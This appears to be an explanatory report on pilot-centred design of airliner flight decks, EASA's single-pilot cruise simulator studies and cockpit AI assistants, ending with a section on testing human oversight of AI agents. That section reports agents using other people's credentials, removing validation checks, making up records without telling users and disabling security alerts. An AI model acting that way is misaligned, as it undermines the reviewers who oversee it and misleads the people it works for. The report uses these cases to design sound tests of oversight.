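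Airbus then changed its own procedure so that an airline learns sooner whether an aircraft with a real failure can still fly. The company has not said which steps it changed or how much time the changes save.

A new procedure was probably the right remedy as well as the cheap one. The staff had a good reason for checking the fault first, and following Airbus's order would have slowed them down at every stop. Even if trained to follow it, they would probably have gone back to their own way under pressure. The finding comes from one airline, though, and others may handle faults differently.

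### Airlines and the original 777

In early 1990, Boeing invited eight airlines to help define a new long-haul aircraft, which became the 777. McKinzie (1996), United Airlines' manager for the programme, describes three two-day meetings at which the airlines could ask for anything. Boeing had proposed a flight deck based on the 767, but the airlines wanted one based on the newer 747-400, and the 777's layout followed the 747-400's.

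They also asked for flat-panel displays, quieter windscreen wipers and electronic checklists. An electronic checklist keeps track of completed steps, which helps an interrupted crew find its place. Crane's *Standardizing Interactive Display Functions on the 777 Flight Deck* reports that Boeing developed the checklist together with the cursor controls that operate it and a common set of rules for interactive displays, to make the whole system easier to learn and use. The 777 entered service with the checklist and flat panels, but Boeing might have adopted them anyway. The 747-400 layout is better evidence of the airlines' influence because Boeing had first proposed a different one.

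Engineers from the first four customers, All Nippon Airways, British Airways, Japan Airlines and United, then moved into offices in Seattle with full access to the design team, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Boeing's Seventh Wonder* (1995). McKinzie recalls that Boeing's staff at first greeted them with "You're here to do what?" Later, meetings often waited for the airline's representative. The airlines contributed more than 300 suggestions. Some changes affected who did a task, such as having flight attendants adjust the cabin temperature instead of the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The New 777*.

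McKinzie's account first appeared in a Boeing magazine, and United was the launch customer. The trade magazine FlightGlobal spoke to All Nippon Airways and concluded that the cooperation was "not quite as elegant as is frequently painted".

The airlines mainly told Boeing what they wanted. Those preferences are useful for choosing a layout or deciding whether to buy an electronic checklist, but they can't show which label a crew will misread in an emergency. Boeing relied on other work for such problems. Its engineers studied the service records of earlier aircraft to find the root causes of known problems, and reviewed the flight deck's messages to keep them to a minimum. Pilots led the analysis of normal and non-normal procedures. Boeing also flew up to 400 simulated flights a month in a laboratory before it assembled the first aircraft. Test pilots did much of that flying, so the laboratory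 was better for finding system faults than for finding what would confuse a line pilot.

### Touchscreens in turbulence

Boeing began working on flight deck touchscreens around 2012. *All Hands on Deck* (Jones, 2022) reports that sceptics at first dismissed them as a fad, but crews soon came to prefer them. A Boeing engineer told Jones that crews "performed much better" with touchscreens, but the article gives no figures. FlightGlobal reported that airlines buying the 777X wanted screens that worked like their phones and tablets. AIN's *Boeing 777X Cockpit to Feature Touchscreen Displays* (2016) credits the decision to put touchscreens in the 777X to results from the ecoDemonstrator, Boeing's programme for testing new technology on aircraft.

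The main worry about touchscreens was turbulence, because the aircraft's motion travels through the pilot's body to the finger and can cause an unintended input. Researchers at TU Delft call this effect biodynamic feedthrough. A flat screen also has no edges to feel, so the pilot has to look at it. *Introduction of touch-screen displays and voice recognition to the commercial flight deck*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, adds that pilots' arms may tire and that pilots can no longer find a control in an emergency by remembering where it is.

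Researchers test how turbulence affects touchscreen use by having people tap, drag and type while a platform shakes them. They vary the motion, button size or screen position, and measure time, errors and workload. In the experiment in *Future Technology on the Flight deck*, 26 people used touchscreens under four conditions, from no turbulence to moderate. As turbulence increased, they made more errors, took longer and reported a higher workload. Screen position also mattered.

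Touchscreens are better for some tasks than for others. Lanoix (2023) had 20 people enter flight data under constant vibration while doing a second task. On-screen keypads were quicker for medium and large changes, with few errors, but rotary knobs were quickest for small ones. An aircraft with both would let pilots use a knob for a slight change of heading and a keypad for a long number.

Button size involves a trade-off as well. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *The research of touch screen usability in civil aircraft cockpit* that 18 mm buttons led to the fewest errors, but 21 mm buttons led to the shortest times and lowest workload. Larger buttons also leave less room for information or push some controls onto another page.

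A sensible fix may help less than engineers expect. In *Turbulent Touch*, Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2017) covered a touchscreen with a stencil, a 3 mm sheet of clear plastic with holes over the buttons, so that pilots could steady a finger against the edge of a hole. The stencil did not make selection faster. It reduced errors on small buttons in strong vibration, but only after the researchers had used a time limit to remove errors caused by the finger lifting off the screen.

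For the 777X, Boeing chose screens that need a firm press, to avoid accidental inputs, and a frame that pilots can hold in turbulence, according to Avionics Magazine's *Rockwell Collins touchscreens to be integrated in the Boeing 777X* (2016). Ten years later, the FAA made hand support part of its general advice. The FAA (2011) had told manufacturers only to "consider" it, "if appropriate". In the 2026 draft, the agency tells them to build it in. It also proposes that:

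- manufacturers test or demonstrate controls over a range of vibration, because theoretical analysis alone is unlikely to be enough;
- when pilots can reach a function through several controls, at least one must still work during vibration;
- touchscreens should use gestures with one or two fingers and avoid any that require turning the wrist;
- when a touchscreen replaces a knob or switch, manufacturers compare the two for performance and safety, as the 2011 version already advised.

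The FAA took some of the material in its draft advisory circular on flight deck controls from issue papers on individual projects, so a problem found on one aircraft can influence another company's design. But the draft sets no maximum error rate for touchscreens. It says only that errors, workload and task times must not be "unacceptable", so a manufacturer and the regulator have to agree on a limit for each project. The guidance is voluntary, and the FAA will consider other ways of meeting the rules. According to AIN's *FAA Seeks Input on Updated Flightdeck Controls Draft Advisory Circular*, the FAA accepted comments until 24 September.

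### When engineers should overrule pilots

Engineers need to treat observed errors differently from pilots' requests. If three crews fail to key in a runway, engineers can dispute the cause but not that it happened. If three pilots ask for a bigger "enter" button, they may have identified a real problem but proposed the wrong solution. Pilots can also prefer a display that they perform worse with, as the captains in the headset study did.

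GAMA warns that some requests conflict with certification requirements. Pilots had long asked Boeing for softer seats, but a seat has to pass a test at 16 times the force of gravity, and if the cushion is too soft, the occupant presses against the rigid frame underneath. Jones reports that engineers layered the cushions for the 777X, which made the seat about twice as soft and still let it pass.

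A pilot may call a control confusing because it differs from the one on an older aircraft. To check whether habit is the cause, engineers can have two groups fly the same scenario, one with experience of the older type and one without. If only the first group makes errors with the control, habit is the likely cause. If those errors would do little harm, engineers may leave the control alone and cover the difference in training. Otherwise, it is safer to change the control, because a pilot under pressure may fall back on an old habit long after the course.

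Airlines also disagree with one another. Glende writes that their requirements can be contradictory, and McKinzie says the eight airlines did not always agree, though they settled most differences on the minibus back to their hotel. A manufacturer can offer a choice, as Boeing does with several mounts for pilots' tablets. This is harder with an alert or a mode display, because every option needs its own tests and a pilot who changes airline may have to learn a new version.

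A compromise sometimes works better than fully meeting one request. Airlines asked Boeing to consider automating the 777X's folding wingtips to reduce workload, but pilots needed to control them in some situations. The wingtips now fold automatically after landing, and the crew also has a control shaped like a wingtip. Test pilots asked for an indicator because the crew can't see the wingtips from the flight deck, and seeing them would not show whether they were locked.

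### Commonality with older aircraft

Airlines often want a new flight deck to resemble those they already fly, partly for financial reasons. This resemblance is called commonality. Boeing (2000) promoted common flight decks as a way to operate several models with a single pool of pilots and to cut "costly training time". FlightGlobal quotes a Boeing pilot as saying that the company linked the 787's design to the 777's to build on its strengths and "minimise the training expense". The 777-9's flight deck resembles both.

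Commonality also has safety benefits. Pilots who reach for a switch in an emergency are more likely to find it if it is in the same place as on the last aircraft they flew. When Boeing gave the 777 electronic flight controls, it kept a conventional control column so that pilots would have familiar cues, although the airlines had discussed sidesticks. ACT ARC notes that standardisation also lets manufacturers apply what they know about how pilots respond to a failure on one aircraft to another of similar design, as long as the failure is not new.

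The main argument against commonality is that it preserves old weaknesses. If crews often misread a display on the existing fleet, copying it avoids a training course but preserves the error. Commonality can also keep new features hidden from pilots. On the MAX, the goal of avoiding simulator training gave Boeing a reason to leave differences out of the pilots' course. A small difference between nearly identical flight decks may also be more dangerous than an obvious one, because a pilot who flies both types in the same week might not remember which one needs an extra press of "enter".

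Airlines save money through commonality as soon as they start training pilots, but a poor display may cause an incident only years later, and nobody may trace it back to the decision to keep that display. This gives manufacturers and airlines a reason to favour commonality more than safety alone would justify. Engineers should be most reluctant to move controls that pilots use quickly and without looking. They have much less reason to keep a display or alert that crews are known to misunderstand, even if every customer asks them to.

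## Simulator tests of digital assistants and single-pilot cruise

Some manufacturers want one pilot to handle part of the flight alone, with software taking over some of the work. EASA commissioned a study that tested the idea with crews in simulators of flight decks built for two pilots.

### One pilot in the cruise

Under the proposal, which EASA calls extended minimum crew operations, one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other sleeps, and both are on duty for take-off and landing. A further step is single-pilot flight, with one pilot in charge from start to finish.

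EASA's rules require two pilots on every jet in commercial service. One may already nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, and the longest flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Under the new proposal, a rest period would last up to two and a half hours, which could let an airline fly a long route with fewer pilots.

The manufacturers point to how automated today's cockpits are. According to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, supporters add that little happens in the cruise, airlines are short of pilots, and crews have been shrinking since the 1950s, when an airliner might carry five people in the cockpit. Airbus and Dassault approached EASA in 2017. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to introduce smaller crews on long flights by 2025. Lufthansa ran trials too, but had no plans to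 adopt the idea.

Dutch and German aerospace researchers studied for EASA whether single-pilot cruise could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) note in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that the manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the new systems they intended to add. The experiments therefore tested the procedure on existing flight decks, without the equipment that is supposed to make it safe.

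### Nine crews in an A350

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe the larger experiment. Nine crews flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 full flight simulator in Munich. In each, the captain left the cockpit and the other pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. When that pilot pressed a call button, the captain returned to the seat about two minutes later. For 15 minutes after the call, the captain was allowed to watch and listen but not to act or join in decisions, to simulate sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

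In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called four times, and the passenger got worse, then better, then had a heart attack. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second message because they expected to get busy. The other five waited until the heart attack, when they had to divert. Several pilots said that on a real flight they would hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason.

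In the second scenario, one hydraulic system failed while the pilot was alone, and another failed as the captain sat down. All nine pilots called the captain within about three minutes, as the procedure required, and switched off the correct pumps. Their median rating of mental demand while alone was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 for the sick passenger. For the hydraulic failures, two pilots gave a rating of 0 and two gave 10.

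The flights also produced errors that a second pilot might have caught:

- One pilot, alone with the sick passenger, turned towards Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed because of strong crosswinds. The mistake came to light when he explained his decision to the captain, and they went to Faro.
- Another switched off the autopilot by accident seconds after the first hydraulic failure. He noticed only because this set off a further alert.

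In eight of the 18 flights, the lone pilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and four of those crews later changed the airport.

These results are hard to compare with normal flying because no crew flew either scenario with two pilots on duty throughout. Another captain, who had come back early and was already helping, also chose Lisbon at first without noticing the closure, so having a second pilot does not always prevent that mistake. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, which ruled out every airport except London, about an hour further away. The researchers could not tell whether the omission was deliberate.

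In other ways the test was easier than a real flight. The captains had been waiting wide awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar, and the crews knew something would interrupt the rest period. Most captains broke the 15-minute rule, for example by helping with the landing calculation, so the lone pilots gave their ratings after getting some help. Pilots called the A350 unusually easy to manage after a failure and thought an A320 or A330 would have been much harder.

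### Five crews before dawn

Dorothee Fischer and colleagues at the German Aerospace Centre studied real sleep in an A320 simulator. They planned for ten crews to fly twice each but could recruit only five, and each flew once. The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. At 6:30 a.m., the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat and the captain flew alone.

Two crews completed the full two and a half hours. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The crews that had rested undisturbed met the same fire 40 minutes after the rest period ended. Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, give these average times from the start of the fire:

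| Action | Undisturbed rest (2 crews) | Woken early (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Push the engine's fire button | 0.9 min | 1.0 min |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.0 min | 1.2 min |
| Release the second extinguisher | 1.8 min | 2.0 min |
| Clear the fire warning | 2.3 min | 6.1 min |

The urgent steps took about the same time in both groups. The large gap in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes on a non-urgent step. In one of the crews woken early, the first officer did not feel fit to act, so the captain did both pilots' tasks and checked his own work.

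Five crews are too few to show that sleep inertia is harmless. The sleep sensors worked for two of the three first officers woken early, and both woke from the lightest stage of sleep. A pilot woken from deep sleep might do worse. An engine fire is also a familiar emergency with a short checklist, unlike the diversion decisions in the A350.

The pilot who stays awake may be a greater concern than the one who is resting. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while they were alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The early start, short night and lack of coffee or food made this more likely, but crews also fly early departures after short nights in normal operations. The captains also kept still and made fewer calls to avoid waking the other pilot, which probably made it harder to stay alert.

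### What a second pilot does without being asked

When two pilots fly together, each can notice if the other becomes ill or confused. In a 1971 study that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that the other pilot was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues want any replacement for the second pilot's monitoring to do as well, but they found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Eye trackers might miss a drowsy pilot in sunglasses. Software that looks for odd inputs has few inputs to check in cruise, when a pilot may touch nothing for a long time.

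A cabin crew member could look in every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment between checks, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Some problems with single-pilot cruise are physiological. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks, which is shorter than the planned rest period. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have 15 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask.

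The researchers found no adequate substitute for cross-checking either. A computer can check predictable tasks, such as turning off the right pump, but not every decision. They concluded that single-pilot cruise "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as normal operations. Evidence of equal safety is lacking, and the experiments were too small to measure how much riskier single-pilot cruise would be.

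### EASA's pause and the unions' case

EASA published the conclusion in June 2025 and paused its work on new rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, the agency will reconsider single-pilot cruise once manufacturers have developed "smart cockpit" systems and tested them rigorously. Those systems would have to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, watch for security threats and act as a backup. Airbus was expected to continue its research, according to AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025).

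Pilots' unions welcomed the pause. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, said the study had confirmed its concerns but was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The European Cockpit Association (ECA) argues that single-pilot cruise is meant to stretch the limits on pilots' working hours, and that the industry's next step would be to remove the second pilot altogether.

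Unions have an obvious interest in pilots' jobs, but EASA's study supports part of their argument about money. The study assumed that limits on working hours would stay as they are, and on that basis predicted no economic benefit. To save much, airlines will probably need longer working days or smaller crews. Some pilots in the A350 trial saw a danger in this. If a flight could reach its destination within the legal hours only when both pilots got their rest, calling the other pilot back could mean abandoning the trip, so the lone pilot would have a strong reason to wait.

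American experience with business jets gives some indirect support to the unions. In September 2026 the FAA stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations certificated for two. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had about twice the accident rate of single-pilot Citations in a lighter certification category. This suggests that removing a pilot from a flight deck meant for two is a bad idea, though the comparison doesn't include two-pilot flights, and the FAA also found poor training and falsified records among the exemption holders.

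### Software that gives advice

After the A350 trials, several pilots asked for software that would recommend a diversion airport. One captain wanted "a different input than one's own". A conventional program could do much of this by comparing runway length with landing distance and checking which airports are open. It would have ruled out Lisbon if its information had been up to date.

Developers are now building assistants that use AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI, an assistant from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial that organises information, compares options and points out uncertainty. Its name echoes FORDEC, a method that airline crews use to make decisions step by step. Kairós says the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the software's reasoning. FOR-DEC AI was one of ten finalists, out of 50 entries, in a competition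 EASA held in September 2026. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the EU-funded RESPONSE project is working on digital assistants that would help land an airliner safely if its only pilot became incapacitated.

A simulator session for an autopilot has to test whether pilots notice that it has failed, but one for a digital assistant also has to test whether they recognize bad advice. An assistant can work normally and still recommend the wrong airport without triggering an alert. The pilot then has to judge the advice, perhaps while dealing with the failure that made it necessary. Line pilots in the Shanghai experiment were slow to respond to a failure without an alert, and bad advice is likely to be at least as hard to spot.

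If an assistant gives bad advice once in every 100 recommendations and five crews each receive four recommendations, the chance that any crew receives bad advice is only 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). Engineers therefore have to script bad advice that resembles the mistakes the software would really make. They can work out the effects of a failed sensor from the wiring, but machine-learning software derives its behaviour from data, so they may not know beforehand which situations will cause errors.

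They also need to score good and bad advice separately. In this invented example, two pilots each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are bad:

| | Follows all advice | Checks the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 990 of 990 | 970 of 990 |
| Bad advice rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 990 | 978 |

The pilot who never checks has the better total but follows all ten bad recommendations, while the other follows only two. Which pilot is safer depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Rejecting a good airport may add an hour of flying, which matters little if a sick passenger has recovered but a great deal if there is a fire on board. Accepting a closed airport could leave the aircraft short of fuel.

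As with any surprise, a crew can react naturally to bad advice only once, so a test with a handful of crews cannot show that such advice rarely misleads pilots. Engineers could learn more by having some crews choose an airport before they see the assistant's recommendation. If those crews do better than crews who see it first, the assistant is probably discouraging pilots from thinking the problem through.

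Kairós leaves the final decision to the pilot, which protects against bad advice only if the pilot has the time and knowledge to disagree. Its explanations also need testing, since a pilot dealing with a double hydraulic failure may not read them, and a fluent explanation could make a wrong answer more convincing.

### EASA's guidance on AI

EASA classifies AI systems by how they relate to the human user. The last column below is an inference from its definitions.

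| Level | EASA's definition, in short | What a simulator session would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Little about pilots |
| 1 | Assists a person in gathering information, analysing it or deciding | Whether pilots can tell good advice from bad |
| 2 | Cooperates or collaborates with people, and decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Whether pilots notice a wrong action in time to reverse it |
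| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Whether the system copes when nobody can step in |

FOR-DEC AI would fall under Level 1. A system that chose the airport and turned the aircraft unless the pilot objected would be Level 2.

EASA sets out its expectations in a concept paper, which is guidance, not law. The human factors chapter of the 2024 version has sections on explanations, teamwork between people and AI, and interface style. EASA distinguishes the explanations a user needs during operation from those that developers and investigators need. For example, a pilot choosing an airport may need one line on why the software rejected the nearest airport, while an engineer investigating a bad recommendation may want the data behind it.

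EASA (2026) proposed a third version in June. It adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards. It covers operations where the human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and include human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace, a news site. In September 2026 Ryan reported that EASA had yet to respond to the comments it had received. A second proposal is to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

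## Testing human oversight of AI systems

Companies increasingly use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks such as changing files, running code or ordering goods online. Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes this pause as the standard safety measure for coding agents. The safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, then depends on a person noticing a bad action and stopping it. Boeing's safety case for MCAS depended on pilots in the same way and assumed a four-second response time, which Boeing could have tested on line pilots. Companies that use AI agents can also test their assumptions about human reviewers.

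### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, a provider (the company that develops a system) must design a "high-risk" AI system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must enable the people assigned to this job, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

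- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Separate checks matter because two people who check the same things in the same way are likely to miss the same error, as the eye-tracking study of Boeing 737 crews suggested.

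The EU has postponed these rules, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system outside the public sector that is already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The rules would not normally cover a coding agent at an ordinary software company.

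Article 14 does not require the provider to test the system on representative users, so a provider could meet most of the list above with a good manual and a stop button and still not know whether anybody would press the button in time. Section 25.1302 goes further and requires aircraft manufacturers to show that trained crews can do their tasks safely. The obvious place to require user testing of AI systems is a harmonised standard, a technical document that companies can follow to show that they comply. These standards are late, which is one of the EU's reasons for the postponement.

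The item on automation bias is especially weak, since a person can know about the bias and still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. The deployer decides how many cases a reviewer handles in a day, and a provider that tests its system with rested reviewers will learn little about the effect of that workload.

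### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a silent error that the checks missed in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. In one task with a silent error, the code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero.

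Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. They had not been idle in the other cases, as the researchers found by following each task step by step:

| What the participant did | Silent-error tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the error | 35 |
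| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways. Most misses happened early, when they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases they looked at the evidence but misread it, much as the Boeing 747 pilots looked at a wrong mode label without noticing anything odd. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error.

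After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. Participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first round and 51% in the second, probably in part because they now knew that the agent's code could pass the checks and still be wrong. Practice may also have helped. Participants checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted.

A visible failure may have a similar but short-lived effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed a correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

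Real reviewers could do better than these volunteers, some of whom said that the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more if the stakes were higher. They could also do worse, because a third of the study's tasks contained a silent error, and reviewers who see one bad action in 200 have much less reason to look for one.

### Advice with a citation attached

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

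In 48 cases, the assistant was wrong and the physician's initial answer was right. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these cases (65%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the wrong advice, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The physicians decided for themselves whether a citation was supportive, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Someone who already finds an answer convincing is more likely to read its source as supporting it. Still, an evaluator who plants bad advice without the references the real product would attach probably makes that advice too easy to reject. The physicians had also committed to an answer first, which many users of such an assistant won't do.

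Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to a pizza order, although the browser showed only two.

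The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve new participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, a modest gain in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. Still, a company that measured only speed and confidence would have judged the interface a clear success.

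### What repetition and volume do

These experiments lasted about an hour, while reviewers at work may approve actions all day for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, the share of reviews in which they approved the code rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which changes were harmless. Reviews also took longer over time, which doesn't fit simple carelessness. Nobody can tell from approval rates alone how many bad changes got through.

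People can stop reviewing an AI agent's requests altogether when there are too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

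*Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that, because of the same fatigue, sending every action to a person can be less safe than sending only some. Suppose a company sends all of its agents' actions to overloaded reviewers, who catch four out of ten harmful ones. If software approved the routine actions instead, it might let one of the ten through, but the less hurried reviewers might catch 70% of the other nine, or about six. These figures are invented, and the result depends on how much detection improves when the load falls, which the company would have to measure.

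### A worked example

The following numbers are also invented. An agent proposes 2,000 actions a week, and 10 of them are harmful. Reviewers told to expect faults catch 80% of the harmful actions. Naive reviewers, who have a normal load and no warning, catch 40%.

| | Reviewers told to expect faults | Naive reviewers, normal load |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught per week | 8 | 4 |
| Harmful actions missed per week | 2 | 6 |
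| Harmful actions missed per year | 104 | 312 |
| Correct decisions, if they reject no harmless action | 99.9% | 99.7% |

If the company tests only the first group, it will expect two misses a week but get six. As in the example of pilots and diversion advice, overall accuracy would hardly reveal the difference.

To measure the 40%, the company could borrow the design of a simulator session. It would use ordinary reviewers, excluding anyone who built the agent or wrote the test. Ten reviewers would each see 200 actions a week, including one harmful action on average, and should keep their other duties and deadlines. Reviewing all 2,000 actions at a minute each would take one person 33 hours, so a trial in which people study 50 actions at leisure would not reproduce the workload.

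Next, the company plants faults. If it adds one harmful action a week to the queue of each of its ten reviewers, it will have planted 40 faults after four weeks, and harmful actions will still be about 1% of what the reviewers see. The software must block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it. The faults should resemble things that agents have done. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions agents that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress and made up replacement records without telling the user. People should agree beforehand that each planted action is harmful. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

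Each planted fault should come with every alert that a real one would set off, along with the usual false alarms. If an agent using the wrong credentials would trigger a security warning, two failed tests and a message from a colleague, the reviewer should get all of them. Boeing's hazard tests left out the accompanying alerts. Some faults remove alerts instead. OpenAI describes an agent that was asked not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It took the request to cover monitoring notifications as well, and disabled security alerts. A test of that scenario should give the reviewer no cue except the missing alerts.

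If the reviewers catch 16 of the 40 planted faults, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 57%. That corresponds to roughly four to seven and a half misses a week. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than the interval suggests, because faults caught by the same person aren't independent, but the result would still rule out a catch rate of 80%. A second group of ten, told to expect faults, would show how much a warning raises the catch rate. The company shouldn't use the same people for both groups, because reviewers who have been warned may keep looking for faults when they are meant to be unprepared.

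A test of human oversight should count how many harmless actions reviewers reject, as well as how many planted faults they catch. A reviewer who blocked everything would catch every fault but make the agent useless. A debriefing afterwards can separate reviewers who never looked from those who looked and misunderstood. A lighter workload might help the first group, and a clearer display might help the second.

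Some of this is already standard advice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting known-bad outputs into the approval stream and measuring whether reviewers catch them. It also recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When a reviewer's load goes over the limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Trained pilots and varied users

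Pilots are a poor model for many people who supervise AI. They hold licences, regularly practise handling failures and work from the same checklists. The user of a coding agent may be a professional or a student, so a single detection rate for all users would mean little. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people respectively.

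That variety is a reason to test more people. Unlike a simulator programme, a planted-fault trial can run on the reviewers' own computers, so a company can practically test beginners and experts separately. It should not assume that frequent users of agents are good at checking them, because in the same study, experience with agents had no detectable link with finding silent errors.

The method works best where someone has a defined job as a reviewer, the arrangement assumed in Article 14. It is much harder to apply to a general chatbot, whose users may ask for anything and don't think of themselves as supervisors. A company could still test common uses, such as medical questions, but it couldn't claim to have tested the whole product.

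Agents are open-ended as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, and that thorough testing costs more than most organisations can afford. Like aircraft engineers, an evaluator could choose a few types of failure to test, such as exceeding permissions or reporting work that the agent hasn't done. This leaves more possible failures untested than in aviation, because an agent's failures are harder to predict.

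### Products that keep changing, and nobody watching

An airline may fly the same flight deck for 20 years, but a software company can replace the model behind an agent several times in one year. The new model may make different mistakes, or fewer but more convincing ones, so the detection rate measured with the old model may no longer hold. Some findings, such as the effect of a reviewer's workload, should carry over because people change more slowly than models do. The company has to repeat the trial to update the other findings, using faults taken from the new model's behaviour. The trial runs alongside normal work, so it could continue all year at a low rate.

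A drawback of continuous testing is that reviewers soon learn that the company plants faults, and the tests then measure how they perform when they expect them. That may be good for safety, since the planted faults act as a drill. But if the company later stops planting them, it should not expect the same performance.

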